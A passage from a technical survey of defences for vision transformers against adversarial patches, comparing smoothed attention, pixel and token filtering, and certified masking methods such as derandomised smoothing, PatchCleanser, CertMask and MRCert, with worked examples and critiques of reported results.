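The constant B grows with the distance between the strongest perturbation against θ₁ and the strongest against θ₂. Under a sparse budget, a tiny update to the weights can move the strongest perturbation to entirely different pixels. This distance is then large, and the gradient can change abruptly. The proposed remedy smooths the loss by combining the trade-off loss with soft labels, which give some probability to classes other than the true one.

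With the smoother loss, the results of one-step training came closer to those of multi-step training. All the scores above come from the ResNet-18 variant, so they don't show whether a ViT would gain as much.

*Towards Robust Vision Transformers* (CVPR 2026) examines what adversarial training does inside a ViT. The researchers found that adversarially trained ViTs rely more on global than on local relations in their early layers, so such training may be a poor match for hybrids with convolutional parts. They also found that the residual path, which carries a layer's input past the layer unchanged, gives attackers useful information. Their two-stage training scheme improved both robustness and generalisation in several kinds of ViT. The work concerns adversarial training in general, and DeiT-Ti's scores above show that a gain against dense perturbations can carry over only partly to patches.

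### Smoothed attention

Gu and colleagues left the training alone and changed the attention formula. They divide every score by a temperature T greater than 1 before applying softmax:

αᵢⱼ = exp(Zᵢⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(Zᵢₖ/T)

Here Zᵢⱼ is the score between query i and key j, and αᵢⱼ is the resulting attention weight. Suppose one key leads 196 equal ones by 9.9, which gives it 99% of the attention at T = 1. At T = 2 the effective lead is only 4.95, and the key's share is

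e⁴·⁹⁵ / (e⁴·⁹⁵ + 196) = 141/337 ≈ 42%

At T = 3 the share falls to 12%. An attacker can regain it by raising the score further, because the lead needed for a given share grows in proportion to T. At T = 2, regaining 99% takes a lead of about 20. Dividing the scores by T has the same effect as shrinking the query and key weights, so the defence makes a takeover harder but doesn't rule it out.

Gu and colleagues tested several temperatures and found that adversarial patches fooled the smoothed ViT less often, while clean accuracy hardly changed. The method also helped DeiT and LeViT but made little difference to Swin. Gu and colleagues describe no attack designed to overcome the smoothing. Attention-Fool is an obvious candidate because it raises the scores before softmax and so still gets a usable gradient.

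They also state that smoothing always brings the attacked output closer to the original clean output. This can't be true in general, because if the patch has no effect, the ordinary model's output equals the clean output exactly, while the smoothed model's output differs from it. Smoothing also increases the attention given to low-scoring patches. A patch that scores five points below the others gets 0.003% of the attention at T = 1 and 0.04% at T = 2, twelve times as much. A smoothed ViT may therefore be worse at ignoring ordinary damage.

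### Filtering the image or the tokens

A defence can also try to clean up the attacked region before the model uses it. Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025), in *Filtered-ViT*, do this with a filter that works on pixels:

1. Around each pixel, take windows 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide.
2. Give each neighbour in a window a weight, which is larger if its colour is similar, if it is close by, and if an attention map marks it as important.
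3. Find the window's weighted median colour, meaning the colour z that minimises Σⱼ wⱼ‖z − xⱼ‖, where xⱼ is a neighbour's colour and wⱼ its weight.
4. Average the three medians, favouring windows whose pixels lie close to their median.
5. Classify many partly masked copies of the filtered image with a ViT and let them vote.

A few extreme values barely change a median, so the filter should remove isolated specks well. A solid patch is harder to remove. A patch covering 1% of a 224 × 224 image is about 22 pixels wide, and for roughly half of its pixels, even the widest window contains only other patch pixels. The filter can blur the attacker's pattern there, but it has no clean pixels from which to restore the image. If the patch attracts attention, step 2 also gives its pixels extra weight.

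Filtered-ViT scored 53.2% against one patch covering 1% of the image, compared with 43.8% for a ViT with voting but no filter and 30.2% for a ResNet50 with voting. Against four such patches, the scores were 46.3%, 31.2% and 18.3% respectively. These scores are stricter than ordinary robust accuracy because an image counts only if the vote passes a safety margin. However, the patches always sat in the corners of the image, and Khanal and colleagues report no attack optimised to survive the filter. It is also unclear why Filtered-ViT's "clean" accuracy falls from 85.1% to 79.8% as the number of patches rises from one to four, since a clean image contains no patches.

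Filtered-ViT was also tested on medical images. On a chest X-ray with a pacemaker, an ordinary ViT predicted a lung mass in 74% of trials and Filtered-ViT did so in 36%. The pacemaker is an accidental artefact, so it does not adapt to the filter as an attacker would.

*STRAP-ViT* (2026) works on tokens. It turns each token's vector into a probability distribution p using softmax and compares it with q, the average distribution at the same position in clean images. The anomaly score is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

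H((p + q)/2) − H(p)/2 − H(q)/2

where H is entropy. The divergence is zero if p equals q and grows as they differ. The defence takes the K tokens with the highest scores and applies a random combination of three transformations: capping the vector's length, shrinking and shifting it, and passing it through softmax. It needs no extra training, and the random choice makes it harder to optimise a patch that survives.

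On ImageNet, a 40 × 40 adversarial patch reduced ViT-B/16's accuracy from 80.5% to 3.6%, and the defence restored it to 78.8%. The defence lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.4 points. The researchers also built an attack with full knowledge of the defence, which kept the patch's anomaly score below the highest score found in the clean image and optimised the patch to survive all three transformations. They report that this attack lowered accuracy by at most 15% from the clean baseline, which would leave it between 65% and 68% at worst.

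That test is more demanding than the one for Filtered-ViT, but its results are still open to doubt. The defence transforms between two and eight tokens. Four tokens cover at most 1,024 of the 1,600 pixels in a 40 × 40 adversarial patch, and the remaining 576 would fill more than two image patches. Patch-Fool needed to alter only one image patch to defeat DeiT-S on most images. *STRAP-ViT*, however, assumes an adversarial patch prepared in advance to work on many images, which is much weaker than one optimised for a single image. The tables also contain errors. One top-5 accuracy is 100.3%, and the results for two, three and four simultaneous patches are identical to those for a different, single-patch attack, so they are not evidence of protection against several patches.

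### Attention as a detector

Other defences try to locate an attack by finding tokens that receive unusually high attention, then suppress those tokens. In *Adversarial Decoys*, Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and Buttazzo (2026) found that high attention is an unreliable sign of where an attack is. An attacker can draw the highest attention to a part of the image that does not cause the error, while the attack keeps much of its effect. A defence that removes the most attended tokens may then remove harmless ones.

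This fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that, without any attack, some ViT tokens in plain background receive strong attention but carry little of their own patch's content. It also suggests that an adversarial patch can change the label without receiving the most attention, although it may still need a substantial share.

### A margin that no patch can overturn

Every defence described so far could fail against an untried attack. Certified defences avoid this by limiting how much of the evidence a patch can affect. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) uses a method called derandomised smoothing, which makes many copies of the image and masks out everything in each copy except one vertical column of pixels. A classifier labels each copy, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

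Let the image be w pixels wide, the visible columns b pixels wide and the adversarial patch m × m pixels. A column can start at any of the w positions and wraps around at the edge, so there are w copies. A column shows part of the patch if it starts anywhere from b − 1 pixels to the left of the patch's left edge up to the patch's right edge. That makes

Δ = m + b − 1

starting positions. In the worst case the attacker controls all Δ of these votes and none of the others. Moving one vote from the leading label to its closest rival cuts the lead by two, so the result is safe if the lead is greater than 2Δ.

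For an image 10 pixels wide, with columns and a patch each 2 pixels wide, Δ = 3, so the lead must exceed 6. If "dog" beats "cat" by 9 votes to 1, the lead is 8 and the attacker can at most narrow the vote to 6 to 4, so the label is certified. If the vote is 8 to 2, the attacker can force a 5–5 tie, so the label is not certified.

For ImageNet, Salman and colleagues used columns 19 pixels wide. A 32 × 32 patch, about 2% of the image, reaches 50 of the 224 copies, so the lead must exceed 100 votes. If all the other votes go to a single rival, the winner needs at least 163. The certified accuracy is the share of test images whose winning label is correct and has a large enough lead. It holds for any patch content and position, even if the attacker knows the model and the defence.

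The argument requires that a patch cannot influence copies in which it is hidden. Filtered-ViT does not meet this condition because it filters the whole image before masking, which spreads the patch into neighbouring pixels. An attention map computed from the whole image could also spread the patch's influence anywhere in the image. Filtered-ViT's robust accuracies use the 2Δ margin, but the margin does not guarantee them.

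### Why ViTs handle masked copies better

The method depends on a classifier that can recognise an object from a narrow strip. Salman and colleagues argue that a ViT should be good at this because it can drop the tokens of fully masked patches, and because attention can relate the remaining tokens from the first layer onwards. A CNN has to process the masked pixels too, and combines distant parts of the strip only after several layers.

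They trained ViTs and ResNets on masked images and certified them with the same settings. WRN-101-2 is a Wide ResNet. Accuracies are in percent, and the last column gives the time to classify 1,024 images.

| Model | Without defence | With defence, no attack | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 51.5 | 22.8 | 18.3 | 15.3 | 149.5 |
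| ViT-S | 79.9 | 63.5 | 36.8 | 31.6 | 27.9 | 14.0 |
| WRN-101-2 | 78.9 | 61.4 | 33.3 | 28.1 | 24.1 | 694.5 |
| ViT-B | 81.8 | 69.3 | 43.8 | 38.3 | 34.3 | 31.5 |

Without the defence, ViT-S is 3.8 points more accurate than ResNet-50, but it leads by 13.3 points in certified accuracy against a 2% patch, so being a better model in general does not fully explain the certified gap. Both models had been trained on masked images, which also makes DeiT-style augmentation a less likely explanation. The gap is smaller on CIFAR-10, where ViT-S certifies 63.8% of images against a 4 × 4 patch and ResNet-50 certifies 59.0%.

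The difference in speed comes from dropping tokens. A column 19 pixels wide touches two or three of the 14 columns of image patches, so the ViT processes 28 or 42 tokens instead of 196. Using only every tenth column position cuts ViT-B's time further, to 3.2 seconds, and lowers its certified accuracy against a 2% patch only from 38.3% to 36.9%.

Wider columns show more of the object, but the patch can also affect more copies. With columns of 37 pixels, the number of copies a 32 × 32 patch can affect, Δ, rises from 50 to 68. For ViT-B the two effects almost cancel, so certified accuracy stays at 38.2%, while accuracy without an attack rises from 69.3% to 73.2%.

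### Hiding the patch with two masks

Later defences hide a small part of the image instead of nearly all of it, which preserves much more accuracy. The best known is PatchCleanser, from 2022. It starts from a set of masks chosen so that any patch of the allowed size fits completely under at least one of them. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, describe the procedure in this form:

1. Classify the image as it is, and again under each mask.
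2. For each mask that changes the label, add every mask in the set as a second one and classify those copies.
3. If all the doubly masked copies agree with the singly masked one, return their label.
4. If no mask passes this test, return the original label.

The defence certifies a clean image if the model gives the right label under every pair of masks. Let M be a mask that covers the attacker's patch. With M applied, the attacked image is identical to the clean one, so the model labels it correctly, both with M alone and with any second mask added. A wrong label cannot pass step 3, because adding M as the second mask hides the patch and restores the right label. So if the patch has changed the original label, the right label from M's copy passes step 3 and replaces it, and if the patch has not changed it, no wrong label can replace it.

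*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares its own method with PatchCleanser on ImageNet. ResMLP cuts the image into patches, as a ViT does, but has no attention. The accuracy without an attack was measured with masks sized for a 2% patch.

| Defence | Model | No attack | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | ResNet | 81.6 | 58.4 | 53.0 | 50.0 |
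| PatchCleanser | ResMLP | 79.4 | 58.4 | 53.8 | 50.7 |
| PatchCleanser | ViT | 83.9 | 66.4 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| CertMask | ResNet | 81.7 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 |
| CertMask | ResMLP | 80.0 | 72.1 | 69.8 | 67.9 |
| CertMask | ViT | 84.5 | 77.6 | 75.5 | 74.0 |

The ViT is ahead under both defences. ResMLP also cuts the image into patches but does about as well as the ResNet, so cutting the image into patches doesn't explain the ViT's lead. Attention may explain it, but this ViT also has more than three times as many parameters as a ResNet-50.

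CertMask has the highest scores reported in 2025 and 2026 for patches of these sizes, but it is doubtful that they are guarantees. It uses a single round of masks, placed so that six of them cover any possible patch. If the masked copies of the image receive different labels and some label has exactly six votes, that label wins; otherwise the majority label wins. The paper's four theorems concern the number of masks needed for this coverage, and none proves that the vote returns the right label.

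Suppose, for example, that there are 20 masks and the true label is "dog". The six masks that cover the patch all give "dog". Of the other 14 copies, the attacker leaves one as "dog", turns six into "cat" and turns seven into "fox". "Dog" then has seven votes and "cat" has exactly six, so "cat" wins. A real patch may not be able to steer the copies so precisely, but a guarantee has to rule this case out. Among the results Lyu and colleagues list that rely on the two-mask argument, the best against a 2% patch is 64.9%, for a ViT trained with an improved way of choosing masks.

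### Certifying an image that someone has already attacked

These certified accuracies describe clean test images, but a deployed system cannot assume that its input is clean. Zhou and colleagues point out that PatchCleanser's check always fails once a patch has changed the label of a certified image. The check requires every masked copy to get the same label as the unmasked image, which now gets the wrong label, while the copy that hides the patch gets the right one. The defence can still return the correct label, but it cannot certify it.

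MRCert uses up to four masks and applies different checks depending on whether the image looks clean or attacked. If the model labels a clean image correctly under every set of four masks, MRCert can certify that image and every version of it with one patch added. In a test on 500 ImageNet images attacked with a 16 × 16 patch, MRCert returned the right label with a certificate for 35.1% of the images that fooled the undefended ViT. PatchCURE, a faster relative of PatchCleanser, did so for none. With a 32 × 32 patch, the figures were 24.8% and zero.

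The extra masks reduce the share of clean images that MRCert can certify. It certifies 57.8% against a 16 × 16 patch and 39.5% against a 32 × 32 patch, compared with 63.5% and 53.4% for PatchCURE. The two methods have about the same accuracy without an attack, at 81% to 82%.

### Natural robustness and certifiability

Natural robustness, the ability to handle ordinary damage or missing parts in an image, does not protect a model from an attacker. DeiT-S, for example, still classifies images well when half of their patches are blacked out, but a single adversarial patch makes it misclassify most images.

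Certified defences can use a ViT's tolerance of missing image regions to guarantee robustness. They classify copies of an image with different parts hidden. If a copy hides the adversarial patch, the ViT can usually still classify what remains. If a copy shows the patch, the patch may draw all of the model's attention, but certification already allows for an error on that copy. ViTs can therefore be both easier to fool with one patch and easier to certify than convolutional networks.

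Training can matter as much as architecture. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applies PatchCleanser to a ResNet-50 that recognises traffic signs. With ordinary training, the defence certified 4.8% of images against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. Training that prepared the network for masked images raised this to 60.0% and reduced clean accuracy by at most 2.4 points. This 55-point gain is several times the difference between ViTs and ResNets in the ImageNet comparisons. Without the special training, PatchCleanser lowered the ResNet's accuracy against real adversarial patches from 76.6% to 74.6%, because the network misread the masked images. The researchers trained each setting only once and used 2,000 test images, but a change this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

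Accuracy under a particular attack gives an upper limit on a model's robustness, while certified accuracy gives a lower limit. The 78.8% that *STRAP-ViT* reports for its own defence is therefore not directly comparable with the 39% it lists for the smoothed ViT and the 62.1% for PatchCleanser. Its own figure comes from one attack, while the other two hold for every possible patch of the stated size. The certified defences might have scored much higher than their guarantees under the attack that *STRAP-ViT* used.

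The guarantees also cover only the shape of attack they were built for. Zhou and colleagues report that PatchCURE cannot certify any 224-pixel image against two patches of 48 × 48 pixels. Scattered pixels are even harder for column smoothing. With columns 19 pixels wide, each changed pixel appears in 19 of the 224 copies, so 12 evenly spaced pixels reach every copy. Even a unanimous vote gives a lead of only 224 votes, and each scattered pixel can cut that lead by 38. The method can therefore certify an image against at most five scattered pixels, although it can certify the same image against a solid patch of more than a thousand pixels.
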